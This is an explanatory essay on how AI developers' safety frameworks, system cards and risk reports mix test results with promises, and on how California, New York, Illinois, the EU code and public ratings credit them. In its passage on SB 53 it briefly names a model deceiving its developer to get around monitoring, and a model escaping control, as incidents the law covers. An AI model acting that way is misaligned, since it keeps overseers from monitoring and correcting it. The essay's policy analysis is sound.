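# Results and promises in AI developers' safety disclosures

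## What developers disclose, and the difference between a result and a commitment

AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish documents about the dangers of their most capable models and the precautions they take. These documents mix two kinds of statement. A demonstrated result is the reported outcome of a completed test, inspection or audit, such as how many questions about pathogens a model answered or how many hours outside testers took to break its safeguards. A narrative commitment is a statement of what the company plans or promises to do. Legislators, people who rate AI companies and ordinary readers have to decide how much weight to give each kind. Promises are easy to write, which is a reason for suspicion, but a company that gets no credit for its promises has less reason to make them.

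### The documents

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how these documents change, describes the common pattern. The developer defines capability thresholds (levels of a dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary), commits to tests that would detect when a model crosses one, and specifies what happens then. A framework stays in force until the company revises it, and revisions can be frequent. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026.

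Developers publish a system card, sometimes called a model card, with a particular model to report the tests they ran, the model's known limits and the safeguards around it. The quality of these cards varies a lot. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models that anyone can download and run. Almost all had a card and about three quarters had fields specific to safety, but the safety sections often gave a general warning about harmful content without explaining how anyone had tested for it. Most models there are far from the frontier, so the finding doesn't carry over directly to the long cards that the largest companies publish.

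The periodic risk report is newer. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes one every three to six months, whether or not it has just released a model. The report covers every model the public can use, plus any internal model that the company judges to pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Staff experts draft it, and the chief executive and a designated "responsible scaling officer" approve it. At least 200 employees see the full text, and the public gets a redacted version. The report overlaps heavily with system cards, but it adds an overall assessment of how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it.

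The last type of disclosure, the transparency report, is required by law. California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer to publish one by the day it deploys a new frontier model. The largest developers must use the report to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement, so the two may be the same document.

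Some safety information never reaches the public. California's large developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader system in which the information shared depends on the recipient. Governments would receive details of training runs, while test results and incident reports would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute their own reports.

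### Five statements

Three questions help sort the statements in these documents. Does the statement concern the past or the future? Could an outsider check it? Has any outsider done so? The last two questions are separate because a test that anyone could repeat may go unrepeated if nobody with the time and money takes it up. The table applies the questions to five invented statements.

| Invented statement | Past or future | Could an outsider check it? | Who might already have done so? |
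|---|---|---|---|
| "The model answered 62% of our virology questions correctly." | Past | Yes, with the questions, the scoring rules and the same version of the model | An outside tester with that access |
| "If a model crosses our biology threshold, we will pause its training." | Future | Only after a crossing, and only from inside the company | Nobody yet |
| "Our safeguards are sufficient for release." | Past tests, plus a forecast | The tests, yes; "sufficient" only against an agreed standard | A reviewer, for the tests |
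| "We monitor all internal use of the model." | Present, and by implication the future | Yes, with access to the company's systems | An auditor |
| "A model crosses the threshold if it can guide a novice through making a known pathogen." | Neither | The wording, yes; it has no outcome to check | Nobody |

A test score is the easiest disclosure to classify. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer reporting that its model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on a public benchmark. To evaluate that figure, an outsider needs the set of prompts, the procedure for judging answers, the scoring rubric and the exact version of the model, and developers typically withhold some of these. The score is still a demonstrated result, because that label depends on what a statement reports. It does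 not mean that anyone has verified the score.

The promise to pause is an if-then commitment, in which the developer promises to apply a stated safeguard, or to stop, if a model turns out to have a stated capability. These commitments vary widely in how much they bind the developer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic also promises to delay if it has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. That promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. An outsider would need to know what Anthropic's executives believe about their rivals to tell whether the later promise applies.

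Goals are weaker still. Anthropic describes the targets in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of planned safety work, as "not hard commitments". Zhu counts statements of any strength, from "must" down to "may", as commitments. That rule is sensible for tracking how a document changes, but a rating scheme that gave all these statements the same points would give the weaker ones far too much credit.

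"Our safeguards are sufficient" is a judgment, though it reads like a finding. Vishwarupe and colleagues separate descriptive claims, such as a percentage on a benchmark, from normative ones, such as "safe enough" or "adequately mitigated". "Sufficient" is clearly normative, because it depends on someone deciding how much risk is tolerable. Developers' documents contain many such claims. The part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) on misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) is built around eight numbered claims, including that expected harm from known misalignment is low and that the company's threat modeling is "sufficient". The layout resembles a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A reviewer could accept every experiment behind those claims and still reject the conclusion. The claim about expected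 harm is also a forecast, since it concerns harm that has not happened.

Descriptions of current practice are perhaps the hardest of the five to classify. In a system card, "we monitor all internal use" looks like a report of fact, but Zhu codes the same sentence in a policy document as the strongest grade of commitment, reasoning that policies use the present tense to state standing obligations. Anthropic explicitly treats descriptions of existing mitigations in its risk reports as both fact and commitment. It undertakes either to keep to the description or to track and report noteworthy departures from it, so it can meet the commitment by reporting that the practice has changed.

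A threshold is a definition, not a result or, by itself, a promise. It has no effect until somebody tests a model against it and the answer has consequences. Precision helps, but even a fairly precise threshold can be hard to apply. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can be met in two ways, one of which is that models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of this threshold, but that ruling it out had come to require more subjective assessments than the company would like.

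A commitment can also become a result over time. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for finding flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met the goal on October 6, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. The commitment is now a result, although Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and graded the outcome. A missed commitment can also lead to a result. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its own deadline, which it could report only because it had published a deadline first.

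News announcements can also mix facts with promises. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the initial training of its latest model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would extend the delay if safety progress did not satisfy it. If the company's account is accurate, the delay under way is a fact. Waiting until January is a plan, and extending the delay is a promise that depends on the company's own judgment of its safety progress.

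### Credit and safety-washing

Developers can earn several kinds of credit for their statements, the most concrete of which is legal compliance. Under California law, a large developer meets one duty by publishing a framework, which consists mostly of commitments, and another by publishing test results with each new model. The law also prohibits the developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with the framework.

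The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on what they disclose, and Vishwarupe and colleagues cite its 2025 sector average of 40 out of 100. Other researchers have graded developers' frameworks. Zhu describes one assessment that scored twelve developers against 65 criteria. A company could do well on one measure and badly on the other, because being open about a model is different from having a detailed policy.

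Reliance, when other people act on what a developer has said, is the hardest form of credit to measure. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* predicts that the disclosures required by a new Illinois law will reshape vendor contracts and the checks that businesses make before they buy. People rely on promises as well as on test results. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a close reading of the February 2026 rewrite, the blogger Zvi complains that the company broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. Investors may also act on what developers say. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei announced the training delay, but a single day's price move can't show how much of the rise was due to the delay, especially so soon after a stock market debut.

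Safety-washing, in the broad sense, means making a model or a company look safer than the facts support. A developer can do this without lying, by publishing an accurate score from a test too easy to reveal danger, or by promising to pause at a threshold it never expects to test for properly. Researchers who study safety benchmarks use the word more narrowly, for presenting progress in capability as progress in safety. For example, a larger model might give fewer false answers simply because it stores more facts, while its developer attributes the improvement to safety work. The score is accurate and the test may be repeatable. This narrower kind of safety-washing relies entirely on results, so refusing to give developers credit for promises would not stop it.

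### From model cards to compulsory frameworks

The model card dates from 2019, when Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, proposed a standard document to accompany a machine-learning model. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Many did so after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where companies pledged to publish such policies. Legislators then built on these frameworks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI obliges its signatories to maintain a framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office. California enacted its law in September 2025, followed by New York that December and Illinois in July 2026. Illinois was the first state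 to require an annual outside audit, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), though its audit and framework requirements don't take effect until 2028. In September 2026 six AI companies also signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

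The question is whether laws, ratings and readers should give developers credit only for demonstrated results, or for commitments as well. One position is that only results should count, because a promise is no evidence that a model is safe. A second is that plans and commitments should count too, because outsiders can hold a company to them and they can shape what it does before it has any results to report. A third is that a commitment should count only when evidence shows that the company can carry it out and that the promised measure would work. The most demanding position is that neither results nor promises should count unless outsiders have checked them.

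## What current laws and public ratings give credit for

The laws passed so far give credit for both results and promises, and link them. In California, a large developer has to follow the framework it publishes, and the results it reports come from assessments under that framework. New York and Illinois have copied most of this arrangement, and the European Union has a more demanding version that companies can choose to sign. Public ratings vary more, with some rewarding openness and others trying to judge how well a company manages danger.

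### California's SB 53

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The Act addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The law would not normally cover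 a misleading claim about how a chatbot treats distressed teenagers.

A large developer's framework has to describe how the company approaches ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of internal use. The text in AGORA sets no threshold, names no test and requires no minimum safeguard. The company has to describe its approach to outside assessment but doesn't have to commission any. A framework could presumably qualify even if it committed the company to very little.

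A company can satisfy the duty to publish with a plan alone. Keeping to the plan is a separate duty, and a company that fails to do so can face a penalty. If a company promises in its framework to pause at some threshold, then reaches the threshold and carries on, the state can sue, even though the law didn't require the promise. This gives narrative commitments legal weight, but it also rewards vagueness, because it's much harder to show that a company broke a promise to "consider appropriate measures" than a promise to stop.

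The company can also change the promise without anyone's permission, and nothing in the Act prevents the new version from being weaker. It must review the framework every year and publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of any material modification. The Act doesn't define "material". For up to 30 days, a company could perhaps be working under rules that no outsider has seen. Still, a developer that openly drops an important commitment must publicly explain why, which it had no legal duty to do before.

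Only large developers have to include results in their transparency reports. Smaller frontier developers have to give only basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers summarise the assessments they conduct under their own frameworks, so the results they must report depend on the tests they promised, and a developer whose framework calls for little testing has little to report. The framework also sets out how the company decides when it has modified an existing model enough to need a new report. The report must state how far outside evaluators were involved, but a developer can lawfully report that they were not involved at all.

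The legislature's own findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The Act makes reporting mandatory, but it doesn't standardise the tests or how companies present them.

Two other duties require developers to report facts. Large developers must send the state a summary of the risks from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The state keeps these reports confidential and will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, starting in 2027.

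### False statements and enforcement in California

The Act bans any frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. It also bans large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. The ban doesn't apply to statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

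The ban on false or misleading statements is easiest to apply to a made-up test score. It is harder to apply to a claim like "Our safeguards are sufficient", because a developer that turns out to be wrong can argue that its judgment was reasonable at the time. An accurate score from a feeble test may be harder still. The state could argue that the score gave a false impression of safety, but without a legal standard for a good test, the developer could reply that its method was reasonable. A broken promise need not have been false when the company made it, so the duty to comply with the framework matters more in that case than the ban.

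Enforcement also has a gap, because the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers every frontier developer but the penalty clause covers only the large ones.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the leading developers it is trivial. The Act has no rule for counting violations, so a long-running breach might cost more than $1 million. Bad publicity from a lawsuit could well deter developers more than the fine.

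No official has to check routinely whether a company is following its framework. The Office of Emergency Services receives the summaries and reviews incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a model or repeat a test. Detecting violations therefore depends largely on employees. SB 53 protects staff who are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General about a violation or a serious danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports and give monthly updates to the person who raised the concern. Employees in other jobs have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

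In September 2026 California passed two more laws on outside scrutiny of AI. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) describes them as the first state standards of their kind. One of them, SB 813, sets up a framework for independent audits, as Ramos reports in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 53 does not require audits.

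### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended version copies its framework requirements from California and drops the original duty to hire a third party for an annual independent compliance audit.

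New York will not require a one-off or annual audit when the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the old article with a new one. None of the ten sections listed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) deals with audits, and the sections on transparency and reporting don't require one either. Some accounts of the law still mention an audit, perhaps because of the earlier version.

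New York's law differs from California's in a few ways. Under the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), a framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" the ten topics, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. Nobody knows yet how differently a court would treat the two wordings. New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable general power. In New York, a developer also needs the office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries on a schedule other than the standard three months.

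Some legislators want to restore outside checks. The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would require large developers to hire a verifier each year. The verifier would report whether the company had complied with its framework and where the framework needed more clarity and detail for anyone to assess compliance properly. The verifier would also compare its own findings with the company's statements about catastrophic risk.

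The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish and follow a framework begin on January 1, 2028. The annual audit requirement begins that same day, or 90 days after a company first counts as a large developer, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same dates. From the start of 2027, large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state, which covers ownership, addresses and contacts rather than safety.

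The transparency report requirement has no later start date of its own, so on a plain reading it also begins in 2027. Illinois would then require large developers to report the results of assessments under their frameworks a year before it required them to have frameworks. This makes little practical difference because California already requires a framework. Illinois also calls for the summaries of assessments and results to be machine-readable, so that outsiders can verify claims more easily. That should help people who compare models, but it doesn't require developers to release their test questions or scoring rules.

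### The European code

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet these duties. The European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) confirms that providers can rely on the Safety and Security chapter to comply with the Act's rules on large-scale risks from such models, which the Act calls systemic risks.

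Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A signatory must maintain its safety framework and carry it out. It must also send the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the text. Each update needs a change log that explains how and why the text changed. These requirements resemble those in California's law, except that the regulator sees the whole document.

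The larger difference is in how the Code treats results. A signatory generally has to send the AI Office a report before putting a model on the market, with its evaluation results and its reasons for concluding that the remaining risk is acceptable. If it can't reach that conclusion, it has committed not to go ahead. SB 53 contains no such condition. A Californian developer could lawfully report an alarming result and release the model anyway, if its own framework allowed this.

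The Code also sets standards for the tests. Evaluations must be rigorous, and elicitation (drawing out the most a model can do) must be at least state of the art. Independent evaluators must take part unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Each company still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and these standards are general, but a regulator can measure the work against them.

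Under the European process, the AI Office receives much more information than the public does. Signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. An ordinary reader may therefore learn more from a Californian transparency report than from the European summaries.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU Code, safety chapter |
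|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 | Published July 2025; voluntary |
| Duty that a plan satisfies | Publishing a framework on ten topics | Same topics, "in detail" | Same as California | Writing a framework and giving it to the AI Office |
| Duties that need reported facts | Assessment results with each new model; internal-use summaries; incident reports | Same | Same, with assessment summaries in machine-readable form | Model report to the AI Office; incident reports |
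| Must the developer follow its framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | Yes, if it signs |
| False statements | Materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk, its management or compliance with the framework, unless made reasonably and in good faith | Same | Same | The AI Act penalises incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information |
| When the framework changes | New text and justification published within 30 days of a material change | Same | Same | New text and change log to the AI Office within five business days |
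| Routine outside check | None in the Act | None | Annual independent audit | AI Office oversight; outside evaluators for most new models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Same as New York | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The fines in the last column are for breaches of the AI Act. A company that departs from the Code loses a convenient way to show that it complies with the Act, and would have to show it by other means.

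### "Trust but verify"

SB 53 grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in which a state working group recommended an approach it summed up as "trust but verify". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement such laws. They start from what they call an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in ineffective policies, but waiting could leave society exposed to serious harm. They no longer regard the harms as hypothetical, since models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

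SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence that legislators can use to write better rules. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies verify their claims. On this view, a framework deserves credit partly for the information it provides. A published threshold shows what a company considers dangerous, and later reports show what happened when the company tested for that danger.

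The statute clearly includes the "trust" half but less of the "verify" half, for the reasons given above. The original recommendations appear to have gone further. Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy* notes that the working group called for external testing of frontier models. SB 53 instead requires developers to describe their approach to outside assessment and disclose how much of it took place. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and describe the law as a first step.

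They also count the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years. They treat it as a matter for implementation, which is reasonable because the statute leaves it open. The evidence dilemma applies here too. A framework that specifies every test gives an investigator something definite to check, but it could tie the company to methods that stop being useful within months. A loose framework lets the company switch to better methods or worse ones. A sensible compromise would require detail about who decides, what evidence they need and what happens if they don't get it, while leaving companies more freedom over the tests. California has limited means to impose even that. Without a general rule-making power, the state might have to sue over a vague framework and argue that it failed to "describe" the company's approach at all.

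*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. It adds that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. The objection about adequacy is correct for the three state laws, under which a company could comply in full by writing a poor framework, following it faithfully and reporting the results honestly. The objection fits the EU less well, because signatories to the Code have to judge the risk acceptable before they proceed, although they make that judgment by their own criteria.

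ARI proposes that the federal government set minimum standards for what counts as adequate and require independent assurance that companies meet them. Defenders of SB 53 have a good objection to the minimum standards. If California had written a list of required tests into law in 2025, some of them would probably be too easy for today's models to be informative, and amending a statute takes time. This is a reason not to fix the content of tests by law, but it doesn't justify leaving out a routine check on whether a company did what its framework promised, since an auditor can check this whichever tests are used. Illinois combined California's flexible frameworks with an audit.

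### Two public ratings

Ratings can go beyond the legal minimum because their makers decide what earns points. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts give companies letter grades. The December 2025 edition graded eight developers on 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, all received grades in the D range.

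Several parts of this index give credit for plans and policies. One grade is for the safety frameworks themselves. The existential safety grade depends partly on whether a company has a strategy for controlling systems far more capable than today's, and the governance grade depends partly on whether it has published its whistleblowing policy. Results count more in the other areas. The current harms grade is based partly on models' scores in outside safety benchmarks. The risk assessment grade depends partly on whether the company has tested for dangerous capabilities and run trials to measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, and on whether outsiders tested the model before release.

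The experts consider more than whether a document exists. No company got more than a D for existential safety, although several had published material on the subject. Relying on the experts' judgment makes the index harder to game than a checklist, but it makes the overall grade harder to interpret. A reader can't tell from a C+ alone how much of the grade a company earned with good plans and how much with good results, so the grades for each area are more useful than the overall one.

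The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities produce, is scored more mechanically. A company earns one point for each of 100 items of information that it discloses adequately. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers had revised the indicators and added new companies, so the fall isn't a reliable measure of growing secrecy. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes image generators, scored 14 each.

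This index also mixes the two kinds of statement. A developer can earn a point for publishing the thresholds at which it would consider a risk unacceptable, which is part of a plan. It can earn another for reporting evaluations of its model's risks, and a third for releasing enough material for outsiders to reproduce them, which no American state law requires. The index measures disclosure, so an alarming result earns the same point as a reassuring one. IBM's score of 95 is good evidence that IBM is open about its models, but almost no evidence about whether they are safer than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Because the points are equal, a company can also raise its score more easily by writing down a threshold, which may take a few meetings, than by running a serious trial of whether a model helps novices with biology, which can take months.

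## The case for crediting only demonstrated results

The main reason to credit only demonstrated results is that readers can use them to distinguish careful AI developers from careless ones, provided that careless developers find good results harder to get. Any developer can promise to test its models thoroughly and to stop if they prove dangerous. Writing that promise takes a careful company and a careless one the same few hours, so readers can't use it to tell which kind of company they are dealing with.

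A careless developer may intend to keep a promise and then fail to fund the work, so the argument doesn't depend on anyone lying. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on how well they had carried out their voluntary AI commitments to the US government. The best scored 83.3% and the worst 13.3%. Some of that gap may exist because the commitments suited some kinds of company better than others. Still, a reader who knew only that a company had signed would have had little idea where in the range it fell.

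### Who leans this way

None of the writers closest to this view fully adopts it. Vishwarupe and colleagues want the machine-learning conference NeurIPS to require reproducibility standards for papers that claim a frontier model is safe. If even confidential reviewers can't see the evidence for a claim, the claim could stay in the paper as context, but it couldn't support a conclusion that the model is below a danger threshold or fit for release. This proposal is stricter than crediting any reported result, since a real score that can't be checked would count for much less. It is also narrower, because it applies only to conference papers and has no rule about promises.

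*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that people should scrutinise every safety claim as though it were false. The code it proposes is meant to make claims easier to audit, not to certify that any system is safe. In a pilot review of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack on its central claim. The sample was small and only one person coded it, but the result fits the broader complaint that safety claims lack outside verification. *From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury) proposes a disclosure standard after finding that outsiders could directly verify only 21% of 61 public claims by AI developers.

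The blog post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticises OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for publishing strong-looking scores on dangerous tasks without explaining why they indicate safety. Its author wants companies to publish their results, explain how they interpret them and say what would change their minds. The last request goes beyond results because it concerns how a company would respond to future evidence.

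*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) asked developers to make verifiable claims, meaning claims precise enough that someone could show them to be false. A promise to publish a report by a certain date passes that test. Crediting only results is therefore mostly an extreme case, but a rating scheme could easily adopt this rule by deleting every indicator that a plan can satisfy.

### Cheap talk

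Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and nobody can verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed sender who reports to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own behaviour alone, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in. Under their assumptions, the messages become more informative as the two sides' interests get closer. According to *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, talk can reveal everything if both sides want the same thing, but it tells the receiver nothing useful if their interests are directly opposed.

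AI developers and their readers have only partly shared interests. Both would like to avoid a catastrophe, but every developer wants to look careful, whether or not it is. If a certain wording made readers more trusting, careless developers would start using it too, and readers would soon have no reason to trust it. This applies to claims that make a company look good. A developer's warning that its own model is unreliable at some task deserves more weight, because the company gains less from being believed.

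But promises aren't always cheap talk. The economic theory paper *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as two ends of a continuum. A promise in a Californian safety framework falls between them, because the state can sue a large developer that breaks it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a promise that works better, a guarantee against breakdowns. Car buyers can't easily judge how well a car was built, but they can see whether it breaks down, so this guarantee can take the place of a guarantee of quality. It is more expensive for makers of badly built cars, because those cars break down more often.

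A safety promise could separate careful developers from careless ones in the same way if breaking it were expensive enough. People who would credit only results can reply that breaking a promise is rarely expensive, because California's fines are small and many promises are loosely worded. That is a good argument against crediting most of today's promises, but it doesn't rule out crediting a promise that a developer would lose a lot of money by breaking.

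### Unravelling

Another advantage of results is that readers can learn something when a company doesn't publish them. Grossman imagines a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that each box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller knows the number. The seller may keep quiet but can't lie, because anyone can count the apples later. A seller with 100 apples will say so. Buyers then know that an unlabelled box holds at most 99, so a seller with 99 gains by labelling it, and the same reasoning continues down to the empty box. Economists call this unravelling. By the end, buyers treat silence as a sign of the worst quality, and almost every seller discloses without a law requiring it.

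In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same conclusion for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't misstate them. The buyer's best attitude is "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

If the argument carried over to AI, a law against false statements would mostly be enough to get developers to disclose their results. Readers would assume that a developer with no published score on a standard biology test had done badly, and any developer with a better score would publish it. This process can't start with vague claims. Grossman notes that a doctor can disclose a class ranking or the number of malpractice suits, while "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" isn't detailed enough to verify. A developer's claim that "our safeguards are sufficient" is also too vague to verify.

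### A worked example

Suppose 60% of developers are careful and 40% are careless, and a reader can't tell them apart. If all of them promise to manage risks responsibly, the reader should still think any given developer has a 60% chance of being careful.

Suppose that 60 out of 100 developers are careful, and that careful developers pass a safety test 90% of the time while careless ones pass it 20% of the time. Then 54 careful developers and 8 careless ones would pass, so a developer that passes has about an 87% chance of being careful. Careful developers should like a rule that credits only demonstrated results, because they can't stand out from the careless 40% when promises are credited.

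The improvement depends entirely on the gap between the two pass rates. If careless developers passed an easier version of the test 80% of the time, a pass would raise the reader's estimate only to about 63%.

The value of a reported pass also depends on how many times the developer took the test. Suppose each developer may take it five times, with independent runs, and report only the best one. Nearly all careful developers will pass at least once, but so will 67% of careless ones, since their chance of failing all five times is 0.8^5, or about 33%. A reported pass then raises the estimate to only about 69%. With twenty attempts, a pass is worth hardly more than the promise.

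| What the reader sees | Share of careful developers that can show it | Share of careless developers that can show it | Reader's estimate that the developer is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A promise that everyone makes | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| A pass on a single run | 90% | 20% | 87% |
| A failure on a single run | 10% | 80% | 16% |
| A pass as the best of five runs | Almost 100% | 67% | 69% |
| A pass as the best of twenty runs | Almost 100% | 99% | 60% |

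Every company in the table reports its run truthfully, but a reader who doesn't know about the other four runs will still think the pass means 87%. This is safety-washing even though the result is real, and a rule that credits only demonstrated results would reward it.

### Hidden runs and missing tests

Developers use hidden runs, at least when they compete on capability. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' preferences, and found that the site had let a few favoured companies test many versions privately and publish only the best. In the paper's simulation, testing 20 versions of a model with an average score of 1200 added about 50 points to the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before one release of Llama 4, according to Yang and Chen's *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026).

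Readers can't simply subtract the inflation because, as Yang and Chen point out, outsiders don't know how many versions a company tried or how similar they were. Similar versions tend to succeed and fail together, so extra attempts raise the best score less. In their scenarios, 27 related versions inflate the best score as much as 5 to 19 unrelated ones would. In the worked example, five runs that always gave the same answer would leave the estimate at 87%, and partly related runs would put it between 69% and 87%.

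Milgrom's result assumes that the buyer can verify a seller's claim to have reported everything it knows. A reader of a system card usually can't verify such a claim, and may not even know whether the developer ran a particular test.

That uncertainty is enough to stop unravelling. Later economists trace this point to Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), a paper on why managers withhold information. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains that a sender with bad evidence can pretend to have none, because a sender with none can't prove it has none. Suppose half of the careful developers and half of the careless ones never ran the test in the example, and the developers that failed it say nothing. A silent developer then has about a 48% chance of being careful. A developer that admits to failing has a 16% chance, so it will prefer to keep quiet.

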